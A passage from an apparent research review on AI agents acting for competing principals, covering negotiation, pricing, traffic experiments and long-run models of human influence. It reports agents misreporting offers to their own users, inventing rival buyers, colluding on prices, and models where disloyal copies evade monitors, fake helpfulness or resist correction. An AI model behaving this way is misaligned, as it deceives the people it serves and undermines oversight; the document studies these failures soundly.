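| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Under the empowerment objective, the most capable assistant harmed the bystander least often, so harm did not rise steadily with ability. The researchers suggest that an assistant that can move any box has more ways to help the user without getting in anyone's way. The ability to freeze the bystander for three steps had opposite effects under the two objectives. The researchers think the goal-directed assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise and froze the bystander to remove it. The empowerment assistant had less reason to interfere because its estimate of the user's empowerment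 already allowed for a bystander who moved at random.

Some of the harm came from doing nothing. In one layout, the bystander started in a corner behind a box, and the assistant left the box there because moving it would not have helped the user.

The 96% is much stronger evidence than the rates near 50%. The definition counts any loss, however small, so if the researchers counted layouts the same way, an assistant with no systematic effect might appear to harm the bystander in about half of them by chance. Harm is also measured against an assistant that acts at random, which most people wouldn't call having no assistant. The layouts are artificial, since the program that generated them looked for places where boxes could hem the user in. The percentages therefore don't estimate how often real assistants would harm bystanders.

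The study holds the two people's behaviour fixed, so it is not an equilibrium analysis. Each person walks to the next goal by a planned route, and the bystander never learns to avoid the assistant, bargain with the user or get an assistant of their own. Any of these responses might reduce the loss, but a second assistant might also start a contest over the boxes.

The researchers also trained an assistant to maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. However, the user reached fewer goals, so a user choosing between the two assistants would have a reason to pick the one that ignores the bystander.

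### Sharing an assistant or having one each

Sharing an assistant could end the bakery quarrel, because one that gave Ruth and Omar equal weight would settle. But if it gave Ruth twice Omar's weight, it would fight on her behalf and settle on his, as the perfectly cooperative agents did when Ruth's agent doubled her payoffs. Critch's rule could turn equal weights into that ratio after a single observation, if Ruth had given what was observed a probability of two-thirds and Omar one-third. Omar would then want to stop sharing and hire his own agent.

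Critch argues that if people can't agree on how a shared machine should treat them, they will fall back on separate machines that may compete. Critch and Russell fear that between nations this could become an arms race that leaves each side less time to make its system safe. They intend their theorem to make sharing more attractive, though it doesn't determine what the starting weights should be.

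Sharing an agent can also give people a reason to lie to it. Ruth gains nothing by deceiving an agent that works only for her, but if she and Omar share one that gives each piece of bakery equipment to whoever values it more, both have reason to exaggerate. Suppose a mixer is worth £300 to Ruth and £400 to Omar. She could get it by claiming it is worth £500 to her. If she then had to pay the £400 that Omar loses, she would have no reason to lie. Payments of this kind are a standard remedy in economics, but Fickinger and colleagues leave money out of their model.

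Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggested in 2016 that a robot might serve a group of people with competing aims. Later assistance games, including those of Laidlaw and Ananthakrishnan and their colleagues, have either one person with one assistant or several people sharing an assistant. None of them has rivals who each teach their own assistant. Delegation games give each rival an assistant but leave out the learning.

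Adding learning to the model could change the results, because a person who teaches an assistant by acting may also inform a rival's assistant. Suppose Ruth's behaviour shows her assistant that she would accept £4,100 rather than fight. If Omar's assistant is watching, it can offer her exactly £4,100. She might do better to teach her assistant less, or in private, but an assistant that knows less about her will sometimes serve her badly.

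## Do AI delegates in experiments behave as the models assume?

Most of the models so far assume that an agent knows its principal's payoffs, pursues them and chooses its best reply to the other agents. Researchers can test this by putting AI agents into games and markets whose equilibria they can calculate. If principals do badly in such a test, their agents may have been disloyal or missed a better move. The agents may also have played well in a game like the bakery quarrel, where better agents would not improve the outcome.

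### Fifty drivers and one warning

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, simulated 50 commuters who choose every day between two identical roads. A road takes 20 minutes when empty and 100 minutes when everyone uses it. If the commuters split evenly, each journey takes 60 minutes, and anyone who switches roads travels almost two minutes longer. The even split is therefore an equilibrium as well as the best arrangement, and the price of anarchy is almost exactly 1. Loyal and competent agents should lose very little.

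Each commuter was a separate copy of GPT-5.4-mini, an OpenAI language model. It saw its own last five journeys and, in some groups, a daily message sent to everyone.

| Daily message | Average journey | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| none | 96 minutes | almost all changed roads every day |
| yesterday's travel time on each road | 71 minutes | swung between the roads less strongly |
| a tip naming yesterday's less crowded road | 64 minutes | stayed fairly close to an even split |
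| the tip, plus a warning that many drivers may switch to that road | 95 minutes | about 96% stayed on one road |

Without a message, the agents switched roads together. In one group, all 29 agents on the slower road switched the next day while 19 of the other 21 stayed, which put 48 of them on the same road. With the warning, agents avoided the emptier road because others might rush to it. With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, a driver on the crowded road takes 95 minutes and could take 26 by switching alone. Agents hardly ever switched, and all ten groups were still stuck after 100 days.

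The agents served their principals badly enough to more than cancel the advantage of playing a game with a good equilibrium. Almost every agent could have gained by changing its own choice, so they weren't playing an equilibrium. They don't seem to have been disloyal either, because nobody benefited.

### Why copies of one model are not separate players

Game theory treats 50 drivers as 50 separate decision-makers, but copies of one model apply nearly the same rule to the same message, so a slight bias in that rule can shift all their choices in the same direction. Under the warning, 98 of 100 agents took the less crowded road on fewer than 10% of days. Only 11 of the 120 people who received the same warning avoided that road as consistently. Some people habitually followed the tip while others avoided it, and on average they took the less crowded road about half the time.

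Similarity helps in Tennenholtz's program equilibrium, where a program cooperates with its exact copy, but when agents choose between two roads, the good outcome requires them to choose differently. Ezaki and colleagues also found that warning only some of the agents worked better than giving all of them the same information. In groups of 20, the average journey took 71 minutes when all agents received travel times, 95 when all received the warning, and 65 when five received the warning and the rest received travel times. The five leaned away from the emptier road and the others leaned towards it, so their errors partly cancelled.

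The result for the bare tip shows that a shared model doesn't always cause a jam. The warning added only about 3 minutes with Claude Haiku 4.5 and about 5 with Gemini 3.5 Flash. The researchers did not test groups that mixed different models. They also told every agent to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged the second-guessing.

### Who bears the cost on the roads

The researchers then recruited 480 people for 36 groups of 20 drivers and paid them a bonus for shorter journeys. The 12 all-human groups averaged 62 minutes, the same as tossing coins would achieve, whether they received travel times or the warning. The other 24 groups mixed people with GPT agents, and everyone in them received the warning.

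| Agents among the 20 drivers | People's average journey | Agents' average journey | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61 minutes | 61 minutes | 61 minutes |
| 10 | 57 minutes | 67 minutes | 62 minutes |
| 15 | 44 minutes | 80 minutes | 71 minutes |

People gradually moved to the road that the agents avoided. If 15 agents use one road and five people use the other, the journeys take 80 and 40 minutes respectively, which is close to what happened. The agents' mistakes helped the people who drove themselves, whereas at the council office, neighbours without agents suffered from everyone else's. The agents in this experiment had no owners, but their mistakes would have hurt any owners they had. In a group with 15 agents, an owner who overrode their agent and switched roads would have cut an 80-minute journey to about 44 minutes.

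### Agents that trade real belongings

Unlike the road agents, the agents in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) had real principals. In December 2025, Claude models interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to buy and sell. Agents then traded for a week without consulting the employees. In Zhu and colleagues' chip game, by contrast, players could stop using their delegates at any turn. The agents in *Project Deal* struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the actual goods.

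Anthropic also ran three simulated versions of the market. In two of them, each person had an even chance of getting an agent based on the small Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of Claude Opus 4.5, its most capable model at the time. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, when the average price was about $20. A broken folding bike sold for $65 through an Opus agent and $38 through a Haiku agent.

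If these two effects simply add up, upgrading both sides changes the price by only 23 cents. Better haggling is then like the extra pages in the ice-cream contest, because each side gains only until the other upgrades too. Opus agents also completed about two more deals per person, but they may have taken some of those deals from Haiku agents.

Owners did not notice the difference, rating the fairness of deals at 4.05 for Opus agents and 4.06 for Haiku agents on a scale where 4 meant even-handed. Of 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku got them. Models in which principals choose their agents assume that principals can tell which agent serves them better, and these people mostly could not. The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues, so a market with hostile strangers might go less smoothly.

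### Do stronger models win better terms?

Anthropic's result matches an experiment with older models. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), nine language models bargained over cars, electronics and homes. When a weaker model sold to DeepSeek-R1, the seller earned on average 9.5% less than when DeepSeek-R1 played both roles. Weaker models buying from DeepSeek-R1 paid about 2% more.

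In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer who knew the likely demand bargained with a seller who did not, and Liang and Xu compared the results with a calculated equilibrium. Agents reached a deal 98.9% of the time, but took about three rounds, compared with 1.25 in the equilibrium. If deals lose value with time, that delay destroys 21% to 34% of the possible gains. Liang and Xu treat this range as a stress test, not as a measure of the actual loss from delay.

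More capable models created more value, but they didn't always keep more of it. The strongest model from Alibaba's Qwen family was the weakest seller against other companies' models and kept only 27% of the gains. When both sides used the same company's models, buyers got 40% of the gains with OpenAI's, 50% with Google's and 70% with Qwen. A tendency shared by every copy of a model could therefore shift prices in favor of buyers or sellers across a whole market.

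The instructions, which told each agent how patient it and its opponent were, mattered even more. The design could explain part of the variation in how agents divided the gains, and these patience levels accounted for 90% of that part. An owner can therefore send an agent less eager for a deal than the owner is, as Schelling described. Because both sides knew the patience levels, the experiment met the condition that makes strategic delegation work.

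Telling an agent in ordinary language to be tough may not have the same result. In Anthropic's market, instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on an agent's chance of selling. They also had no significant effect on what it earned or paid, after allowing for asking prices. *Agentic Interactions* reports that outcomes depended on who had written an agent's instructions at least as much as on shared information or code, and that they varied, if anything, more than when people bargained for themselves. Delegation may therefore preserve differences in bargaining skill between owners.

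### Agents that break their instructions

In the 2025 experiment, Qwen2.5-7B exceeded the buyer's budget in 11.8% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 6.3% and most of the other models in fewer than 3%. Some buyer agents with generous budgets told the seller how much they had, despite an instruction not to reveal it unless necessary, and then paid more than the list price. In Liang and Xu's negotiations, the weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one party 19.2% of the time, mid-level models 0.6% and the strongest never. These errors cost principals money and brought the agents nothing, so incompetence explains them better than disloyalty. A program that checks each contract for losses before it is signed would stop many of them.

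Misreporting to a principal looks more like disloyalty. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, ran 11,200 negotiations with eight recent models. An agent either received its user's preferences in writing or had to consult a simulated user, played by another language model, who also approved the final deal. Agents with a simulated user earned 13.7% more on average, although they started with less information.

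A loyal agent that always played its best could not have improved this way, since the written preferences contained what it needed. The improvement was largest when the agents haggled over a price (36%) or split $100 (26%), where one side's gain is the other's loss. It disappeared in two games with more room for mutually useful swaps. The user's advice seems to have caused the improvement, because agents did no better when the user sent only neutral messages.

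But agents with a user present also misled or pressured the other side about twice as often, for example by inventing rival buyers. They mistreated their own user in 14.3% of games. One agent reported an offer of $52 when the real offer was $48, and others claimed to have sent offers they had not sent. This behaviour was not associated with higher payoffs and persisted even when the user was passive, so Pan and colleagues regard it as a failure rather than a bargaining tactic. It could still harm users, who rely on such reports when deciding whether to accept a deal. The researchers used another AI system to identify the misconduct.

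Training may also leave agents too obliging. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) argues that models learn to help whoever they are talking to, which is wrong when that person is on the other side. According to *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), new instructions or training could reduce leaks of secrets on the loyalty benchmark PrincipalBench only by making agents refuse too much.

Business agents also pay more than they need to. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), where models run simulated companies, accepting a supplier's first quote scores 0.50 and bargaining down to the supplier's cost scores 1. The best of 18 models scored 0.81 and the worst 0.60. Only 73 of 12,060 negotiations with honest suppliers ended without a deal.

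### Sellers that keep prices high

Pricing experiments come closest to the theory in which loyal agents harm outsiders. In 2024, Fish and colleagues had GPT-4 agents set prices for two competing firms and told them to maximise long-run profit. Prices rose above the competitive level although the agents could not communicate. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) repeated the test with four firms and cheap models from four companies, again without mentioning coordination.

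If each bottle costs 1 to make, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. Charging the monopoly price instead of the competitive one raises each firm's profit from 0.08 to 0.20 per round. Markets of Claude agents captured 79% of that increase, Gemini agents 72% and DeepSeek agents 24%. GPT agents captured none because their prices drifted above the monopoly price and they lost customers. This hurt both owners and customers, while the Claude and Gemini agents helped their owners at the customers' expense.

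High prices can be an equilibrium only if sellers expect rivals to punish undercutting. A firm that charged 1.50 while the others held 2.05 would earn 0.34 in that round instead of 0.20. Once a mixed market had settled, Gemini agents responded to only about one in five new price cuts. Their rivals charged a few cents less and collected more of the profit, so the Gemini agents' owners paid most of the cost of keeping prices up, and DeepSeek's owners gained the most. The agents raised prices together but did not defend their principals' shares well.

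The way a firm runs its agent can matter as much as the model it buys. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied two sellers of identical goods in a market where the cheaper seller takes every customer, so prices should fall almost to cost. Agents that saw the full price history and set a new price every round kept prices high against copies of themselves. Agents that revised their pricing only occasionally, from summaries of their own profits, moved towards the competitive price. A regulator who read only the agent's instructions and the model's name could miss this difference.

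It is unclear whether telling agents not to collude is enough to stop them. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found its agents sensitive to a plain instruction to avoid collusion. But Lee describes a study by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which such an instruction did not reduce collusion, but outside enforcement did. The firms in that study chose quantities rather than prices, which may explain the difference.

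Real markets offer some support. As Lee recounts, profit margins at German petrol stations rose when both firms in a local market adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. The software was not necessarily a language model, so this is evidence about automated pricing in general.

### Shared resources and shared risks

Evidence on other social dilemmas is thinner. Ezaki and colleagues cite earlier work in which groups of language models struggled to limit their use of a common resource. Overuse alone doesn't show whether an agent is incompetent, because loyal agents would also overuse the resource whenever each owner keeps the gain and everyone shares the damage.

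Loyal agents can succeed, however, when the risk is collective. Suppose ten neighbours need £1,000 for a flood wall and each will lose £500 without it. If the others have paid £900, an agent should pay the last £100 to save its owner £500, but if they have paid nothing, its £100 won't get the wall built. Everyone paying and nobody paying are therefore both equilibria, and agents built on the same model might all expect the same one, whether good or bad.

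Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, review older experiments that mixed people with very simple programs. A few programs that acted at random improved people's coordination, and programs that always cooperated helped sustain cooperation among more selfish people. Such a program helps the group partly because it doesn't maximise one owner's payoff, so an owner would have a reason to replace it with one that does. Han and colleagues list as an open question whether delegating to AI makes people more or less cooperative. They also note that many models treat artificial agents as independent, although some may belong to the same company.

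### Results that date quickly

Hadfield and Koh warned in 2025 that findings about one generation of AI agents may not hold for the next. They noted that GPT-4 Turbo, the best performer in a 2024 test of strategic reasoning, did only 33% better than guessing. The budget failures of GPT-3.5 and Qwen2.5-7B are weak evidence about the models that companies would use now. By April 2026, four months after the trades, Anthropic was already calling Opus 4.5 its "then-frontier" model. Lee used the cheapest models with their reasoning turned off or set to a minimum, so stronger models may charge different prices.

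Newer models don't always do better. Letting GPT-5.4-mini reason before choosing a road cut the average journey time under the warning from about 92 minutes to between 70 and 75. GPT-6 Luna, a newer model, jammed one road in all ten runs at its default reasoning setting. Five of those runs used only the tip that had kept the older model close to an even split. GPT-6 Luna did not cause a jam when its reasoning was turned off.

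## How much influence do people keep over time?

Suppose a hundred people own all the land, firms and machines in a country, and each has an agent that does exactly what its owner wants. The agents may sue and outbid one another for years, but whatever one owner loses another gains, apart from what the agents use up in fighting. Together, the hundred people still own everything that is left. Loyal agents can't reduce the formal claims of people as a group, so anyone who predicts that people will lose influence has to explain how that would happen.

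People can lose influence over time because contests between agents waste resources. Strong agents can also shift wealth and control over decisions from some people to others. People can lose skills they no longer use, or come to depend on AI while AI or its owners stop depending on them. Agents can also drift, with less loyal versions gradually replacing loyal ones. Long-run models differ in which of these effects they include and in whose goals the AI serves.

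| Model | How people lose influence | Whose goals the AI serves |
|---|---|---|
| Contests with unequal costs | waste, and prizes that go to better-equipped people | its owner's |
| Bargaining over resources | dependence and drift | a mixture of its own and people's |
| Coevolution of people and AI | drift, and loss of independent ability | whatever helps it spread |
| Skill and delegation | loss of skill | not modelled |
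| Trading economies | money drains to the AI | its own |
| Growth with full automation | people's work loses its value | not modelled |

Only the contest models assume that an agent is loyal to one owner, and they cover a single contest. The other models need to be adapted somewhat before they apply to loyal agents.

### Bargaining with an AI that may stop needing people

In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, Aydin Mohseni treats people and AI systems as two parties that bargain over how to divide the world's resources. People's payoff is

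1 − *e*^(−*s* × *x*)

where *x* is their share of the resources, *s* is how productive resources are in their hands, and *e* is about 2.718. Before AI, people had everything and *s* was 1. If AI raises *s* to 10, a share of 0.1 gives the same payoff, so people need only a tenth of the resources to match their former position.

Suppose the AI doesn't care about people at all. Using all the resources, it could make 100 units of whatever it wants if people helped it, or 70 units alone. Its independence is then 0.7. If it gives people 30% of the resources in return for their help, it makes 70 units, the same as it would make alone, so it will never give them more than that. People need only 10%, so there is room for a deal. The room disappears when independence reaches 0.9. (This assumes that a tenth of the resources is also enough to keep people working.)

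The AI's capability doesn't affect this limit. If the AI became a thousand times as capable, it would make a thousand times as much both with people's help and without it.

People may not get a good deal even when one is possible, because bargaining guarantees them only what they would have if the talks failed. Suppose failure would cost them half of their former payoff, and 5% of the resources is enough to keep them working. Even if an AI depended on them completely, with overwhelming bargaining power it would give them exactly 5%, leaving them with about 62% of their former payoff. In Mohseni's main illustration, resources become three times as productive, so trade could protect people until the AI is two-thirds independent of them. But the AI's bargaining power is rising too, so trade stops protecting them at about one-third.

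People can also threaten to do damage. If they could destroy a fifth of what the AI could make, even a fully independent AI would leave them their tenth. But if its output then grew tenfold and the damage they could do stayed the same, they could destroy only a fiftieth of its output, which is too little to secure their tenth.

Competition among AIs can get people the full value of their help, but that value shrinks as the AIs learn to do without it. If several AIs bid for people's help and people can work with only one, the bids rise until the winner gains nothing from winning. People then get 30% of the resources when the AIs' independence from people is 0.7, but only 5% when it is 0.95.

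### When the AI cares about people

Mohseni measures alignment as the weight, from 0 to 1, that the AI puts on people's payoff, with the rest on its own goal. Suppose the AI is fully independent and has all the bargaining power, and resources in human hands are ten times as productive as before. The weight needed to keep people at their former position is

capability / (capability + 3.68)

where capability is what the AI can make from all the resources, and 3.68 is the rate at which people's payoff rises with their share once they have their tenth. The weight is 0.73 for a capability of 10, 0.96 for 100 and 0.996 for 1,000. A more capable AI gives up more by leaving people their tenth, so it has to care about them more to do so.

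This result depends on how the two sides' uses for resources grow. If people's productivity rose as fast as the AI's capability, the weight needed would stay at 0.73. Mohseni therefore claims that alignment must become nearly perfect only under a "premise of insatiable goals", which holds that the AI can always find a use for more resources and that its gain from them grows faster than people's. The exact numbers also depend on the units used to measure the two payoffs.

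At a weight of 1, people and AI have no conflict. But AI can serve some people perfectly and still leave others worse off, which is the case that matters for loyal agents. For this case, Mohseni treats the AI as a tool and whoever controls it as the other party in the bargain. The weight then measures how much those people care about everyone else, and independence is the share of output that the owners' machines could produce without anyone else's work. If independence passes 0.9 and the owners care little about others, trade no longer protects the people who own no AI, although people as a group still hold everything. The average person could be better off than before while most people are worse off.

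Owners also differ in what they can withhold. If an AI can buy the same help from several identical groups, each group gets only what it would have if the talks failed. In one of Mohseni's examples, 5% of the population controls something the AI can't get elsewhere, such as computing power. This group needs no goodwill from the AI until independence passes 0.92, while the rest need an alignment weight of 0.81 when independence is only 0.5. This gap comes from assuming that the rest bargain more weakly and lose more if talks fail. If they matched the small group on both, they would need no goodwill at 0.5 either.

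The model's most important assumption here is that nobody has a secure claim to what they owned before, so resources go to whoever bargains best. If courts enforce ownership, people who own homes, land or shares can fall back on those assets when talks fail. Mohseni accepts that people keep their former position if the AI takes nothing from them, but points out that the AI could outbid them for land, energy and materials without any violence. Such bidding hurts tenants but benefits landowners, so for loyal agents the outcome depends heavily on who owns things at the start, which the model leaves out.

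### Which agents spread?

Even if agents start out loyal, disloyal ones may spread faster. Suppose loyal versions of an AI leave people 10% of the resources they handle, disloyal versions leave nothing, and each version spreads in proportion to what it keeps. The disloyal versions take over unless somebody penalises them. If monitors catch one in four disloyal agents and take half of its resources, the average penalty is 12.5%. This is more than the 10% that loyal versions give up, so the disloyal versions die out. If monitors catch only one in six, the average penalty is about 8% and the disloyal versions take over.

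The danger is greater if the monitors are AI systems from the same population, because disloyal monitors don't report anyone. With the numbers above, loyalty survives only while fewer than 20% of the systems are disloyal.

Mohseni counts it as a penalty when developers retire a version or customers abandon it. Owners have good reason to drop an agent that cheats them, so selection for cheating should be weak where owners can see what their agents do. But the participants in Anthropic's market mostly couldn't tell which agent had served them better.

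Lo and Zhao (2026) give a different reason why helpful versions might survive in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*. They treat AI systems as a population in which each copy earns resources it can use to make more copies. Helpful copies use some of their resources to provide a service to people, while the others use everything to copy themselves. Occasionally, a failure hits every copy of a model at once, and the copies need people to restore them. If people restore only the helpful ones, a model with no helpful copies dies out at the first failure.

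Suppose a failure happens with probability *p* in each cycle of training and deployment, helping costs a share *c* of a copy's resources, and *f* is the share of copies that help. Apart from a constant, the model's average growth is

*p* × log(*f*) + (1 − *p*) × log(1 − *c* × *f*)

which is highest at *f* = *p*/*c*. If failures happen in 2% of cycles and helping costs 10%, selection favours a model in which 20% of copies help. Helping works as insurance, and rare disasters justify only a little of it.

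The insurance loses its value if the copies can recover without people. With these numbers, selection favours no helping once copies can restore themselves about a fifth as well as people can. If copies can't restore themselves at all, people must still be selective, restoring more than about 86% of the helpful copies and fewer than 14% of the others. Checking which copies helped takes effort, so if everyone shares the benefit equally, people who check do worse than those who don't, and checking dies out.

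Lo and Zhao also test whether selection favours enough helping to keep the human population from shrinking. It did in 2.4% of 400,000 random combinations of parameters when people only restored copies after failures, and in 36% when people also gave copies they judged helpful a bonus worth 20% of a copy's normal yield. The researchers chose the parameter ranges for illustration, so these percentages are not probabilities of real outcomes. The lower figure leaves out ordinary commerce, in which customers pay for useful service. In the model, if the extra reward for helping at least makes up for what a copy gives up by helping, selection favours copies that always help, however rare failures are.

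Punishing unhelpful copies too harshly can favor copies that fake helpfulness. Suppose inspectors misjudge one copy in ten, helping reduces a copy's growth by 10%, and faking helpfulness reduces it by 15%. Honest helpers spread fastest if copies judged unhelpful lose 30% of their growth, but fakers spread fastest if the penalty is 90%, because misjudged honest copies then lose so much growth. Loyal agents wouldn't fake helpfulness, so this result concerns drift.

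### How much independent ability survives?

One part of Lo and Zhao's analysis applies even to perfectly loyal agents. People choose whether to keep the ability to manage without AI. Keeping it costs them something in ordinary times, and it protects them when AI fails. In the model, only independent people have children in a generation when AI fails, and children inherit their parents' tendency to stay independent. The mathematics is the same as for helpful copies, so selection preserves

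independent share = chance of failure / cost of independence

If independence reduces reproduction by 30% and AI fails in one generation out of ten, a third of people stay independent. If AI fails in only one generation out of a hundred, about 3% do.

Lo and Zhao assume that people's power to restrict AI grows with the number of people who can manage without it. Suppose a fully independent population could cut a disobedient system's growth by half, and obeying reduces a system's growth by 20%. Then at least 40% of people must be independent for a system to grow as fast by obeying as by disobeying. If AI fails in one generation out of ten, too few people stay independent, and more reliable AI leaves even fewer.

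Inheritance is a slow and doubtful mechanism for the loss of independence, because a human generation lasts 25 to 30 years and schools or employers can teach independence to people whose parents never had it. If schools and employers stopped teaching it, the loss could be much faster than the model suggests.

### Losing skills within a lifetime

*The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) models a faster loss, in which skill grows with practice and fades when people leave their tasks to AI. In the model, *H* is people's skill and *D* is the share of tasks they delegate, both between 0 and 1, and *K* is the AI's ability on the same scale as *H*.

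rate of change of skill = α(*H* + 0.01)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − β*HD*

rate of change of delegation = γ(*K* − *H*)*D*(1 − *D*) + δ*D*²(1 − *D*)

In the first equation, α is the speed of learning and β the speed of forgetting. People learn faster when they already know something and when they do more of the tasks themselves. In the second equation, people delegate more when the AI is better than they are (at a speed set by γ) and when others delegate (at a speed set by δ). Delegating lowers people's skill, which makes the AI look better by comparison and leads them to delegate more.

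One source for the speed of forgetting is a study in which doctors' detection of growths during colonoscopies fell by 21% after 12 weeks of working with AI. A speed of 0.02 a week reproduces this drop if delegation is total. But Park and colleagues chose the speed to fit that single figure, so the match doesn't test the equations.

They then simulated 100 people whose AI failed 5% of the time:

| AI's ability (*K*) | Average skill that people kept |
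|---|---|
| below 0.80 | above 0.80 |
| 0.85 | 0.59 |
| 0.90 | 0.16 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 |

Skill falls most steeply when the AI's ability is near 0.85, and this threshold stayed between about 0.82 and 0.92 when Park and colleagues varied their assumptions. In the equations, full skill without delegation and total delegation without skill are both stable for any ability below 1. The threshold appears only in the simulation, where random variation pushes people from one state to the other. Park and colleagues call it a hypothesis. By their conversion of exam and coding scores, GPT-4 reached 0.86 in March 2023. In their data, particular skills have declined since AI and other tools arrived, but have not suddenly collapsed.

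They also describe the loss as practically irreversible, and suggest that a society that delegated for ten years might need centuries to recover. Their equation doesn't support this if people actually stop delegating. With *D* at zero, going from no skill to half of full skill takes about 4.6/α, while forgetting 99% of a skill under total delegation takes about 4.6/β. The two times are equal if people learn as fast as they forget. In the researchers' fit to school mathematics scores in 15 countries, learning is about three times as fast as forgetting. In the model, people stay unskilled mainly because they keep delegating, since a person with no skill always finds the AI better.

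Forced practice helps people keep their skills. With an AI of ability 0.9, people who did a fifth of their tasks without it kept a skill of 0.31 instead of 0.16, where 1 is full skill. They had to do 40% of their tasks without it to keep more than 0.5. Making the AI unavailable a quarter of the time also raised average skill, from 0.13 to 0.35.

A person can lose a skill without losing influence. Someone who can no longer read a map can still choose the destination, and change it, if a loyal agent finds the way. Skill matters for influence when the agent fails, when its owner has to judge whether it is still loyal, or when the owner needs to know enough to have an opinion at all. The equations describe the loss of skill but none of these consequences.

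The equations also assume that people compare themselves with the AI today and ignore what practice will be worth later. In Yang, Mudireddy and colleagues (2026), *Adopting AI Technologies without Traps*, workers do plan ahead. A low-skilled worker who faces a training task earns 10 by doing it and 15 by handing it to AI, but doing it brings a 30% chance of becoming highly skilled. Highly skilled workers earn 100 by solving new kinds of problem, on which AI earns only 1. The best plan is to do the training tasks by hand and leave the repetitive ones to AI. A loyal agent that cared about its owner's long-run interests would recommend the same. The numbers are illustrative, and if AI could also solve the new problems, workers would have little reason to practise.

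### What people earn and what they spend

People also have influence because others need to hire them. Mohseni summarises growth models by Korinek and Suh (2024) and Restrepo (2025) in which, once AI can do every task, wages fall to the cost of the computing that replaces human work. If the computing that does an hour of accounting costs 50p, no employer will pay an accountant more than 50p for that hour. An hour of work then earns the same whether a person or a machine does it, so if machines do 999 hours of work for every hour people do, people receive a thousandth of all the money paid for work.

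Cheap computing also makes many goods cheaper, so a wage of 50p need not mean poverty. But a strike would achieve nothing, since employers could replace the strikers at the same price. Income, and the bargaining power that comes with it, would go to people who own computers, land and other assets. This conclusion depends on AI doing every task. People might keep paying extra for human nurses or musicians, and new kinds of work might keep appearing, in which case wages need not fall that low.

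In *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless*, Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026) look at spending instead of earning. Suppose a village trades with an outside AI company, and the total amount of money is fixed. In each period the village spends a share *p* of its money on the company's services, and the company spends a share *q* of its money on the village's goods. In the long run, the village holds *q*/(*p* + *q*) of all the money.

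Let *q* be 20%, and suppose a pound spent in the village is worth 1 to the villagers and a pound spent on AI is worth 1.5. If the village spends 20% of its money on AI, it ends up with half of all the money and a payoff of 0.55 per period. If it spends 80%, it ends up with a fifth of the money and a payoff of 0.28. If it never buys from the company, it eventually holds all the money and its payoff is 1. Although a pound spent on AI is worth more to the villagers, less of it comes back to the village.

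Even if the company spent everything it earned in the village, a village that bought only from the company would hold just half of the money. The company's services would therefore have to be worth at least twice as much per pound as local ones. Cai and colleagues prove that in a two-agent economy, neither agent buys from the other in equilibrium unless doing so at least doubles each agent's benefit per pound. They also find equilibria among three or more agents in which the others avoid buying from the most powerful AI agents, which contribute nothing to them.

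In equilibrium, the village therefore protects itself by refusing to trade. But here the village decides as a single buyer. If a thousand villagers each shop for themselves, nearly all of the money lost through one villager's purchase would have gone to neighbours, so each villager has a reason to buy the better service. Together they drain the village of money, much as the neighbours' agents clogged the council office.

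Other assumptions make the drain look worse than it would be. The model assumes that the benefit of a pound never changes. In a real economy, the village's goods would get cheaper as its money ran out, and outsiders would buy more of them. The model also assumes that the AI serves only itself. If the villagers owned the company, its profits would come back to them. If the agents are loyal, the model describes a transfer from people who buy AI services to the people who own them.

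### The case that people keep their influence

Together, these points make a fairly strong case for optimism. Loyal agents don't take their owners' property, so where the law protects ownership, people keep what they have. Growth then makes a small share go further. If resources became a hundred times as productive, people would need only 1% of them to be as well off as before, and trade could secure this until the AI's independence reached 0.99. Customers who pay for helpful service give AI companies a reason to keep their systems helpful. People who see that a skill will be valuable later can keep practising it.

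The economics writer Noah Smith, whose argument Mohseni discusses, argues that even if AI becomes better at everything, the total amount of AI is limited, so people may still find well-paid work in tasks that aren't worth using AI for. But he notes that if energy can always be turned into more computing, AI could outbid people for the energy they need to live. Mohseni adds that people's work must also be worth more than the share of resources they need.

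Mutual dependence can protect people too. In Lo and Zhao's model, AI that can't recover from failures without people never drives the human population to zero. As the human population falls, people can restore fewer AI copies, so the next failures shrink the AI population. It then does less harm, and people recover. Once AI can recover and grow quickly without people, this protection is gone, and the result depends on a race between human growth and AI growth. In one set of 1,000 simulations from the same starting point, people won within ten generations 52% of the time.

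Much of this case concerns how well people live, but someone who needs 1% of the world's resources to live as well as before may have no say over the other 99%. Mohseni addresses this in an extension where people value the power to correct the AI as well as what they consume. Suppose they value the two equally, the AI has all the bargaining power, and it would otherwise achieve its goal completely. The AI will then accept correction only if it puts a weight of at least 0.5 on people's payoff when corrections succeed half the time, and at least two-thirds when they always succeed. The required weight rises because an AI with its own goal loses more by allowing correction that works better. Unlike the weight needed to protect people's resources, this one doesn't keep rising with capability.

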